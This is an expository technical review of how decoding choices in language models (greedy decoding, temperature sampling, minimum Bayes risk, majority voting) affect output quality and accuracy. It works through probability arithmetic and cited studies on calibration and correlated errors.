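If a small number of bad texts hide the good ones, the most probable text should be good once the bad ones are excluded. *MAP's not dead yet* tested this on a Chinese-to-English translation model by finding the most probable translation of each length up to 12 tokens. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable translation overall was empty, but the most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The most probable translation of a given length was nearly always fluent if the length allowed a complete sentence.

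Exact search at realistic lengths took too much computation, so the researchers also tried an approximate method on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model without instruction training. They modified beam search by adding a classifier that predicted whether a partial response would turn out well. Human raters preferred the modified version's responses in 55.0% of cases and those from ordinary beam search in 30.5%. However, the classifier learned from a model that scores general quality, so it probably did more than remove degenerate outputs.

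*Making the Most of your Model* accepts Eikema and Aziz's point that critics should judge a model by its whole distribution. It does not dispute their argument that the mode has too little probability to mean much, but examines what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable texts can still be useful.

### Instruction-tuned models

Training a model to follow instructions reduces the problem but does not remove it. *MAP's not dead yet* computed the exact modes of three models with 7 billion parameters for 1,000 instructions. LLaMA's mode was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Guanaco's mode was also often a piece of the prompt, and for 46 instructions Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

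The requests for which LLaMA's most probable response was not empty were mostly factual ones with a single answer, while those for which Alpaca's and Guanaco's was empty were generally open-ended. This suggests that searching for the most probable response is safer for short factual answers than for long or open-ended ones.

Evidence on newer models is less direct because it comes from sampled responses, not exact modes. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the average number of plausible next tokens a model has, calculated as the exponential of the entropy per token. Training models to be helpful and safe cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

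With so few plausible tokens at each step, sampling would usually pick the most probable one, so greedy text should be closer to typical text. But the number of plausible responses still grows exponentially with length. A reasoning model in the study averaged 1.23 plausible tokens per step, which would allow about 10⁹⁰ plausible responses of 1,000 tokens.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether more probable responses are more often correct. They ran eight decoding methods on six tests, using Qwen and Olmo models of up to about 8 billion parameters. When they compared responses to different questions, the more probable ones were usually more accurate, at least for instruction-trained models. Probability is therefore a useful sign of which questions a model can answer.

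Probability was a poor guide to choosing among responses to the same question. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each question at T = 0.25 and calculated the correlation between probability and correctness. The correlations were positive about as often as negative, and averaged around zero on every test except MATH500, where the average was positive. Changing a method's settings usually produced more probable responses, but these were often less accurate. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling on all the tests.

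These results make the evidence from mathematics look less general, because power sampling did well on MATH500, the one test where choosing a more probable response tended to help. The models in the study were small, and most ran without long reasoning, so the results may differ for the largest reasoning models.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the output with the best expected score, instead of the highest probability. It needs a scoring function u(y, h), which measures how good an output h would be if y were the right one. The method then picks the h with the highest average score over all the texts y that the model might produce, weighted by their probabilities:

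h* = argmaxₕ Σᵧ p(y) × u(y, h)

Suppose a model gives the empty text a probability of 20% and each of five good translations 16%, so the empty text is the most probable output. Let the score be 1 for identical texts, 0.7 for two different good translations, and 0 for the empty text compared with a good translation. The empty text then has an expected score of 0.20. Each good translation has an expected score of 0.16 × 1 + 0.64 × 0.7, or about 0.61, because it also scores 0.7 against the other four. Choosing the text with the highest expected score therefore returns a good translation.

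Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts, so in practice the software draws a number of samples and compares each one with all the others. Eikema and Aziz used 30 samples, which takes about 900 comparisons per sentence. Their scoring function was METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference translation, which they also used to judge the results:

| Languages (test sets, both directions) | One sample at T = 1 | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of the 30 samples |
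|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| English with Sinhala or Nepali | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The last column shows the result of always choosing the best sample, which requires knowing the human translation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding did much better than a single sample. It beat beam search for Sinhala and Nepali, where the models were most uncertain, but not for German. The comparison somewhat favours it, because the same measure was used to select and judge the translations.

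The method can only choose among texts the model has already produced. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) avoids this limit by converting responses into a structured form in which software can compute the best output directly. That output need not match any of the samples, and it did better than the best sample chosen in the usual way.

The result also depends on the scoring function. In the coin example, all heads is the best choice if the score counts matching flips. If the score is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, a text's expected score is its probability, so the method returns the mode. But an exact match is rarely all that counts for a translation or an explanation, and with other scores the mode may not be the best choice. If the score is 1 whenever two responses reach the same final answer, the method becomes a majority vote.

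## The most probable text and the most probable answer

The argument for temperature zero also assumes that the most probable text contains the most probable answer. This assumption can be false, because several less probable texts that share a different answer can have a higher total probability than the most probable text.

The answer probability of an answer a is the summed probability of all texts that end in it:

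P(a) = Σ p(y), summed over every text y that ends in a

When the model writes a chain of thought before it answers, the sum has an extremely large number of terms, and greedy decoding follows only one of them.

### Three ways to start a problem

Suppose a model starts a problem with method A with probability 0.40, method B with probability 0.35, or method C with probability 0.25. Each method leads to one fixed text. A's text ends in the wrong answer, and the other two end in the right one. Greedy decoding picks A, so it is wrong every time. Searching for a more probable text would not help, because A's text is already the most probable one. Yet the right answer has a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

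One sample at T = 1 is therefore right 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the software squares the three probabilities to get 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625 and rescales them, so B and C together come up about 54% of the time. The figure falls to 42% at T = 0.25 and 21% at T = 0.1.

Changing the temperature never changes which tokens are more probable than others, but here it changes which answer is more probable. Lowering it shrinks the probabilities of B and C separately, relative to A, before they are added together. Below about T = 0.38, the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Power sampling can make majority votes less accurate in the same way.

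A majority vote estimates answer probabilities, because the share of samples that end in an answer approximates that answer's probability. The vote returns the answer with the largest share. In the example, a vote over five samples at T = 1 is right 68% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. But at T = 0.25, more samples would make the vote wrong more often.

Nothing in this arithmetic favours sampling in general. If A leads to the right answer, and B and C both lead to the same wrong one, greedy decoding is always right and a large vote is almost always wrong:

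| Method | A wrong, B and C right | A right, B and C wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% |
| One sample at T = 0.5 | 54% | 46% |
| One sample at T = 1 | 60% | 40% |
| Majority vote over 5 samples at T = 1 | 68% | 32% |
| Majority vote over 101 samples at T = 1 | 98% | 2% |
| At least one of 5 samples at T = 1 is right | 99% | 92% |

If B and C instead led to two different wrong answers, A's answer would be the most common at 40%, and a vote over many samples would return it. Voting can succeed even when most samples are wrong, as long as the wrong samples are split among different answers.

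Reports on sampling often quote pass@k as well as single-sample accuracy and majority-vote accuracy, and the three are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. It is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer, such as a programmer who can run each candidate program against tests. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, its pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

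Pass@k can be high even when the other two figures are poor. Guessing at random on a four-option question gives a pass@16 of 99%. A rise in pass@k therefore does not show that users who receive a single answer will benefit.

### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced majority voting over chains of thought, which they called self-consistency. They gave four models a few worked examples in the prompt, drew 40 responses per question at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, and took the most common final answer. They compared this with one greedy response to the same prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

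| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | CommonsenseQA, greedy | CommonsenseQA, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 81.5 |

Voting helped most on arithmetic, where there are often several valid ways to reach the same number. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same final answer, while incorrect reasoning tends to lead to many different ones. This may not hold for every model or question.

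The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text. With PaLM on GSM8K, this scored 59.9%, compared with 74.4% for the plain vote and 56.5% for greedy decoding. Sampling already produces probable texts more often, so the weights count probability twice and let a few highly probable texts dominate the vote. Adjusting the weights for length made them almost equal, which brought the score back to 74.1%. This is fairly direct evidence that counting answers is more useful than looking for probable texts.

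The experiment compared a vote over 40 sampled responses with one greedy response, so it does not show that a single sample is more accurate than a greedy response. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared single samples at T = 0.7 with greedy responses, using three small Qwen2.5 models on two mathematics tests. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the six model-test pairs, where greedy decoding was 5.7 points ahead. Most of the benefit of self-consistency therefore seems to come from the vote.

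*Enhancing Reasoning Accuracy in Large Language Models During Inference Time* (2026) used far fewer samples, drawing six responses per question at T = 0.8 and top-p 0.9 on a mix of science, mathematics and coding questions. A verifier model accepted 64.9% of the voted answers, compared with 56.2% of the greedy ones.

Language models did all the judging in this experiment. One extracted the final answer from each response, another chose the most common answer by meaning, and the verifier compared that answer with the reference answer. An error by any of them could change the score. The researchers do not state how many questions they used, so it is unclear how much of the 8.7-point difference is due to chance. In their other two experiments, the verifier accepted 48.7% and 47.2% of ordinary single responses, so the baseline varied by about as much as the reported gain.

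### One answer in several wordings

An answer's probability can also be split when the model does no reasoning, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model is asked for the most populous country in North America and gives "Canada" a probability of 0.40, "USA" 0.35 and "United States" 0.25. Greedy decoding returns "Canada", although the model gives the right country a total probability of 0.60.

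*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in multiple-choice tests. Researchers at the time often took a model's answer to be the option whose text had the highest probability after the question. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is correct but not on the list. The unusual phrase "whirlpool bath" then receives little, and "puddle" can score higher than the correct option.

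Their correction divides the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". This removes the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

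Holtzman, West and colleagues tested whether competition between wordings caused the problem by building a version of the task that removed it. The original version asks whether "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM" is more probable after "the bar closed because". The flipped version compares the probability of "the bar closed" after each of the two reasons, so the model always scores the same text. If competition were the problem, plain probability should do better on the flipped version. It did better for four of eight models, tied for one and did worse for three, including the two largest. The evidence that competition causes the problem is therefore weaker than the evidence that the correction helps.

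Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out that competing wordings can change a model's choice only if the probability left for texts outside the listed options is at least as large as the gap between the top two options. For example, if a model gives one option a probability of 0.55 and another 0.35, all other texts share the remaining 0.10. Even if every one of those texts were a rewording of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, and the model would still choose the first.

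Including the options in the prompt shrinks the leftover probability. With two worked examples and models trained to follow instructions, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of predictions on any of the three tests. This is probably a minor problem for current chatbots that choose from a visible list. But when answers are free-form, a vote that compares exact strings will split between "2" and "two". *PoTRE* (2026) counted matching strings on tests with structured answers, but used a language model to group responses by meaning on free-form finance tasks.

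### Reasoning behind an unlikely first token

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, showed that greedy decoding could hide a model's reasoning. They gave models without instruction training only a question, with no examples or request to reason. They then started a separate response with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continued each one greedily.

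One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses if one costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The answer is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. The greedy response from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, was "$60.00", and several responses that began with other first tokens also gave 60. Only the response that began with the tenth most probable first token, "We", worked through the problem and reached the right answer. A majority vote over the responses would have returned 60.

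Wang and Zhou found the good responses by measuring how sure the model was when it wrote the final answer. For each token of the answer, they took the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, then averaged the gaps. The average was 0.029 for the greedy answer of 60 and 0.994 for the worked answer of 64. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, choosing the response with the largest average gap gave the right answer 72% of the time, compared with 44% for greedy decoding and 37% for choosing the response whose text was most probable.

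| Method | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | PaLM-2 Large, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over 10 samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, chosen by the gap | 25.1% | 63.2% |

Ordinary sampling did not have the same effect, because the model was so likely to answer immediately that most samples contained no reasoning. A single sample from Mistral-7B at T = 0.7 scored 7.5%, below greedy decoding. These results matter less for current models, which are already trained to write out their reasoning. PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K after instruction training, so the training had roughly the same effect as forcing the first tokens.

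### Different temperatures solve different problems

When software can check each answer, pass@k is the relevant measure, and the best temperature may differ from one question to the next. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on five tests. They drew 1,024 responses per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1, plus one greedy response. Using all the temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more questions on average than using only the 1,024 responses at T = 0.6.

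One AIME problem is to count the zeros of sin(7π sin(5x)) between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in 2 of 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. This alone is weak evidence that temperature matters. If the chance of success were the same at both temperatures, two successes would both occur at T = 0.7 a quarter of the time.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the gain came from drawing about twelve times as many responses. They drew 13,312 responses per question at T = 0.7 from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025. This produced correct final numbers on a few more questions, but GPT-5 checked the reasoning and judged these to be lucky guesses. Spreading the responses over several temperatures solved 6.7 percentage points more of the questions. This supports their explanation, but the difference is two problems for one model.

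Some of the average gain may also come from lucky guesses. The largest gain was on Hi-ToM, a multiple-choice test about what characters in a story believe, where Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.0% to 55.0%. Wu and colleagues say that weaker models sometimes solve these questions for spurious reasons. Without Hi-ToM, the average gain falls to 6.6 points. Average accuracy over the 1,024 responses was nearly the same at every temperature, so changing the temperature would make little difference to someone who asks only once.

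A larger study found a much smaller benefit from mixing temperatures. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models on programming, mathematics and Hi-ToM questions, typically with 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. Either the model is right at temperature zero and its chance of success falls as the temperature rises, or it is wrong at zero and its chance rises to a peak and then falls.

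Many questions with a peak close to temperature zero were easy. The model usually answered them correctly at a low temperature, but its greedy response was wrong. For questions with the first shape, however, randomness can only introduce errors.

Mixing temperatures in the best possible proportions beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sample counts. Most of this advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues tuned the fixed temperature to the number of samples. Wu and colleagues compared their mixture with T = 0.6, which they had not tuned for 1,024 samples, so part of their gain may come from the choice of baseline.

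Splitting samples between temperatures leaves fewer at each one. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, and each question has a 2% chance of being solved per sample at its own best temperature, no chance at the other's, and a 1.5% chance at a compromise temperature. With 100 samples per question, taking 50 at each best temperature solves each question with a probability of 64%, while taking all 100 at the compromise solves each with a probability of 78%. If the chance per sample at the compromise were only 0.5%, the 78% would fall to 39%, and splitting would be better. As a rule, splitting is better only if a question's chance at its best temperature is more than twice its chance at the compromise.

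The number of samples also determines which questions the temperature affects most. With ten samples, these are questions that the model gets right about 1 time in 10. A question it gets right half the time will almost certainly be solved at any reasonable temperature, and one it gets right 1 time in 10,000 almost certainly will not be. Orly and colleagues found that questions of similar difficulty mostly had overlapping ranges of good temperatures, which explains why a single well-chosen temperature works nearly as well as a mixture.

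### Choosing a temperature for a vote

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured how much the temperature matters when a user can afford many samples. They ran majority votes with 13 models on 200 competition mathematics problems from the MATH test. On 100 programming problems from a test called MBPP, they ran 13 models and counted a problem as solved if any sample passed the tests. The table shows the average accuracy lost at each fixed temperature with 128 samples, in percentage points, compared with the best temperature for each model:

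| Temperature | MATH, majority vote | MBPP, at least one correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

Near temperature zero, the samples are mostly copies of one another, so drawing 128 of them helps little. The best fixed temperature was lower for the vote than for the programming problems. A programming problem needs only one correct sample, even if many others are wrong, while a vote fails if any single wrong answer gets more samples than the correct one.

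The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. With Mistral-7B-Instruct on MATH, lower temperatures worked better with few samples and higher ones with many, although the best range changed little beyond 32 samples. Models fine-tuned for mathematics remained accurate at higher temperatures. One such version of Mistral-7B stayed within 2 points of its best accuracy from T = 0.5 to T = 1.5, while the base model did so only from 0.3 to 0.7.

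Du and colleagues used this pattern to choose a temperature without knowing any correct answers. As the temperature rises, the entropy of the model's next-token distributions increases slowly at first and then sharply. They explain the sharp increase with a simple model of compounding errors, in which each unsuitable token makes further unsuitable tokens more likely. Their method picks the temperature where the sharp increase begins, and adds 0.1 if only one sample needs to be correct. It lost 0.3 points on MATH and 0.5 on MBPP, while the best fixed temperature for each test lost 0.8 and 0.9 points. The difference is about one problem on MATH and less than one on MBPP, so a fixed temperature of about 0.7 or 0.9 is nearly as good.

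### When wrong answers agree

As the number of samples grows, a majority vote returns the most probable answer at the chosen temperature, whether or not it is correct. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that when voters tend to make the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong majority approaches, as the group grows, the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

Voting over sampled answers can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled 64 responses to each of the 198 GPQA questions from two small models at T = 0.7. The vote did worse than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

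Both results are possible because voting over many samples pushes the chance of success on each question towards 0 or 1. If the right answer has a probability of 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time but a large vote is almost never right, so voting loses about 30 points. If the right answer has a probability of 0.45 and no other answer has more than 0.3, voting gains about 55 points, which offsets the loss on almost two questions of the first kind.

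Agreement among the samples did not show when the majority vote could be trusted. When at least three quarters of a model's samples agreed, their common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, which is little better than guessing among four options. Both models are small and neither writes a long chain of thought, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning models.

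Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the effect of reasoning directly by switching it on and off in the same models, across five tests and 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong responses to the same question were more likely to give the same wrong answer with reasoning on. Reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which a vote could make a difference, by a factor of 2.7, so the overall harm was smaller than the repeated errors alone would suggest.

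Stronger models also repeat their errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, rewording each question without changing its meaning. The models answered about nine in ten correctly. According to Bahuguna, 60% of the errors came with highly consistent answers, and 77.7% of those errors were identical across every rewording. The experiment reworded the questions rather than resampling the responses, but a vote over the rewordings would have returned those identical wrong answers.

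Using models from several companies does not fully solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions that all four answered, and all four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. The excess was statistically significant for two of the Claude models but not for Claude Opus 4.7, which shared only 12 wrongly answered questions with GPT-4.1.

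A vote can also choose a wrong answer when the right one is among the samples. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) reports tests of models that planned sequences of software tools. With Qwen3.5-9B, a second run of the vote chose the same wrong plan on 24 of the 25 tasks where the first had failed. With GPT-4o-mini, the correct plan with the most votes was within two votes of the wrong winner in only one of 18 cases, so a few more samples would rarely have changed the result.

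A method that overrules the vote could in principle recover these answers, but it can also replace correct ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression, and counts them separately because overall accuracy shows only the difference between the two. Althoubi tried the simpler approach of giving more weight to responses that look more confident. It was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of method, test and model. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

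## The most probable answer and the correct answer

The argument for temperature zero also assumes that the most probable answer is correct, or at least correct more often than any other. Whether it is depends largely on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers a probability of 70% each, about 700 of them are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which answers are wrong.

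### When the most probable answer is the best guess

Suppose that the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, that the model is calibrated, and that each correct answer scores one point. Let the options have probabilities q₁ to qₖ. Because the model is calibrated, option i is right with probability qᵢ, so choosing it scores qᵢ points on average. A decoding rule that picks option i with probability rᵢ has an expected score of

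r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + … + rₖqₖ

The expected accuracy of any rule that relies only on the options' probabilities is a weighted average of those probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding always achieves the largest, so no such rule can beat it.

If a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and each is correct that often, greedy decoding always picks the first and is right 60% of the time. Sampling at T = 1 picks the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%.

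The proof requires calibration for every option, not only the most probable one. Suppose the most probable option has a probability of 40% and is right 40% of the time, but an option with a probability of 30% is right 60% of the time. Always choosing the 30% option would then be more accurate than greedy decoding. This cannot happen if the most probable option is right more than half the time, because the other options together are right less than half the time.

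Whether a model should give its most probable answer also depends on how answers are scored. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose a rule that gives one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so declining to answer is better. But nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

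### When the favourite is often wrong

Now suppose that, on questions with two options, a model gives one option a probability of 90%, but that option is correct only 40% of the time. Greedy decoding would get 40% of the answers right, and sampling at T = 1 would get 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42%. Choosing at random would get 50%, and always choosing the less probable option would get 60%.

On any one question, a single sample at T = 1 is correct with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, while the greedy answer is either always right or always wrong. Over a whole test, taking one sample per question therefore beats greedy decoding on average only if the mean probability assigned to the right answer exceeds the fraction of questions greedy decoding gets right.

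Overconfidence alone does not make sampling more accurate than greedy decoding. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 90% and that answer is right 60% of the time, the model is badly overconfident, but greedy decoding is right 60% of the time and sampling 58%. In general, if the more probable of two answers has probability c and is right at rate r, the accuracy of sampling minus that of greedy decoding is (1 − c)(1 − 2r), which is positive only if the more probable answer is wrong more than half the time.

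Temperature changes how strongly the model's preference affects the result. If the right answer has probability q at T = 1 and there are two options, its probability at temperature T is

p_T = q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

The odds of the right answer are therefore q/(1 − q) raised to the power 1/T. If q is above one half, the odds are above 1, and lowering the temperature raises them. If q is below one half, lowering the temperature reduces them. The table shows the chance of a correct answer for four values of q, and the average score on a test where 40% of the questions have q = 0.9 and 60% have q = 0.45:

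| Temperature | q = 0.9 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.45 | q = 0.1 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 55.1% | 47.5% | 25.0% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 1.2% | 63.6% |
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 83.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 58.6% |
| 0.1 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 40.0% |

Greedy decoding does badly on this test because the model gives the wrong answer a slightly higher probability than the correct one on most questions. If q were 0.55 on those questions instead of 0.45, greedy decoding would score 100% and sampling at T = 1 would score 69%. A small difference in what the model has learned can therefore determine which method is better.

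### Questions with short answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, extended the argument for greedy decoding to imperfectly calibrated models and tested it on questions about images. They define calibration error as the average gap between an answer's probability under the model and its chance of being correct. Under one of their conditions, greedy decoding is on average at least as accurate as sampling if the average probability of the model's top answers exceeds that of its sampled answers by at least the sum of their calibration errors.

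For example, suppose the top answers have an average probability of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.05, and the sampled answers have an average probability of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.07. Greedy accuracy is then at least 75%, and sampling accuracy is at most 72%.

Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling, using three models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. Greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than one standard deviation in 24 of 27 combinations of model, test and temperature. It lost only once, when LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.8% with greedy decoding and 35.7% with top-p sampling on one test. LLaVA-1.5 also had the worst calibration for its top answers, which fits the theory, but three models are too few to establish the pattern.

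If a model reasons before it answers, the same argument can apply to the final answer once the reasoning is written. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, and chose only the answer greedily. This did better than using the original method for the whole response in 20 of 21 comparisons, though most gains were below one point.

How the final token is decoded may matter even less in other models. Bahuguna examined Qwen2.5-7B's sampled responses to the GPQA questions. Even in responses whose answer differed from the majority's, the chosen letter was typically at least 700 million times as probable as the next most likely letter. The reasoning had effectively determined the answer, so choosing the final letter greedily would have changed almost nothing.

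### Why a wrong answer can be the favourite

A model learns to match its training text, which contains errors. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same myth and the rest answer correctly, a model that matches them perfectly gives the myth a probability of 70%. Greedy decoding then repeats the myth every time, while sampling at T = 1 gives the correct answer 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues cite TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, as evidence that models copy errors from their training data. They add that later training reduces some of these errors.

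Different models often favour the same wrong answer, as GPT-4.1 and some Claude models did on GPQA. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question on a Colombian law test chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models are more likely to share their errors.

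Models sometimes favour an answer for reasons that have little to do with the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini chose option D for only about 15% of 48 questions, although D was correct for 25% of them. They still avoided D when the researchers shuffled the options. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, though 48 questions are too few to measure the drop precisely.

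Rare facts cause a different problem. A birthday does not follow from anything else, so a model that has never seen it can only guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model makes false statements about such facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. The share seen once is a standard estimate of how many facts the data leaves out. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

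*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found the same roughly linear relationship in simulations. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated but in some cases halved its false statements, so better calibration does not always mean fewer errors.

The theorem describes responses sampled at T = 1. Greedy decoding can avoid some of these errors if "I don't know" is the model's most probable response, but it cannot supply a date the model never learned. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Greedy decoding would normally return the same date every time, which would hide the model's uncertainty.

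Sampling does not help either if the right answer has almost no probability. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, although the correct answer is 1. Kalai and colleagues suggest the task is difficult because the model reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right.

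### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, satisfy users or solve problems. Post-training usually makes a model more useful, but it can damage calibration.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. They sampled 50 responses per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size.

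Their explanation is that training to predict text penalises miscalibration. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would improve its predictions. Training should lead the model to make this adjustment, provided it can estimate from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer.

Post-training often breaks this link because it rewards other things. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between pairs of responses was much worse. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that preference training made models overconfident. Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement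 learning but not afterwards.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models with several reward schemes. Rewarding only correct answers produced the most overconfidence, while schemes that also scored the model's confidence produced good calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another cause of overconfidence, which is that the models used to score responses during training often give confident responses higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

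Widely used models can be severely overconfident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that, on average, 89% of GPT-4.1's responses to a GPQA question gave the same answer, but this answer was right only 48% of the time. Sampling a single response instead of choosing the most common answer could raise accuracy by at most 11 points, because the two differ only 11% of the time on average.

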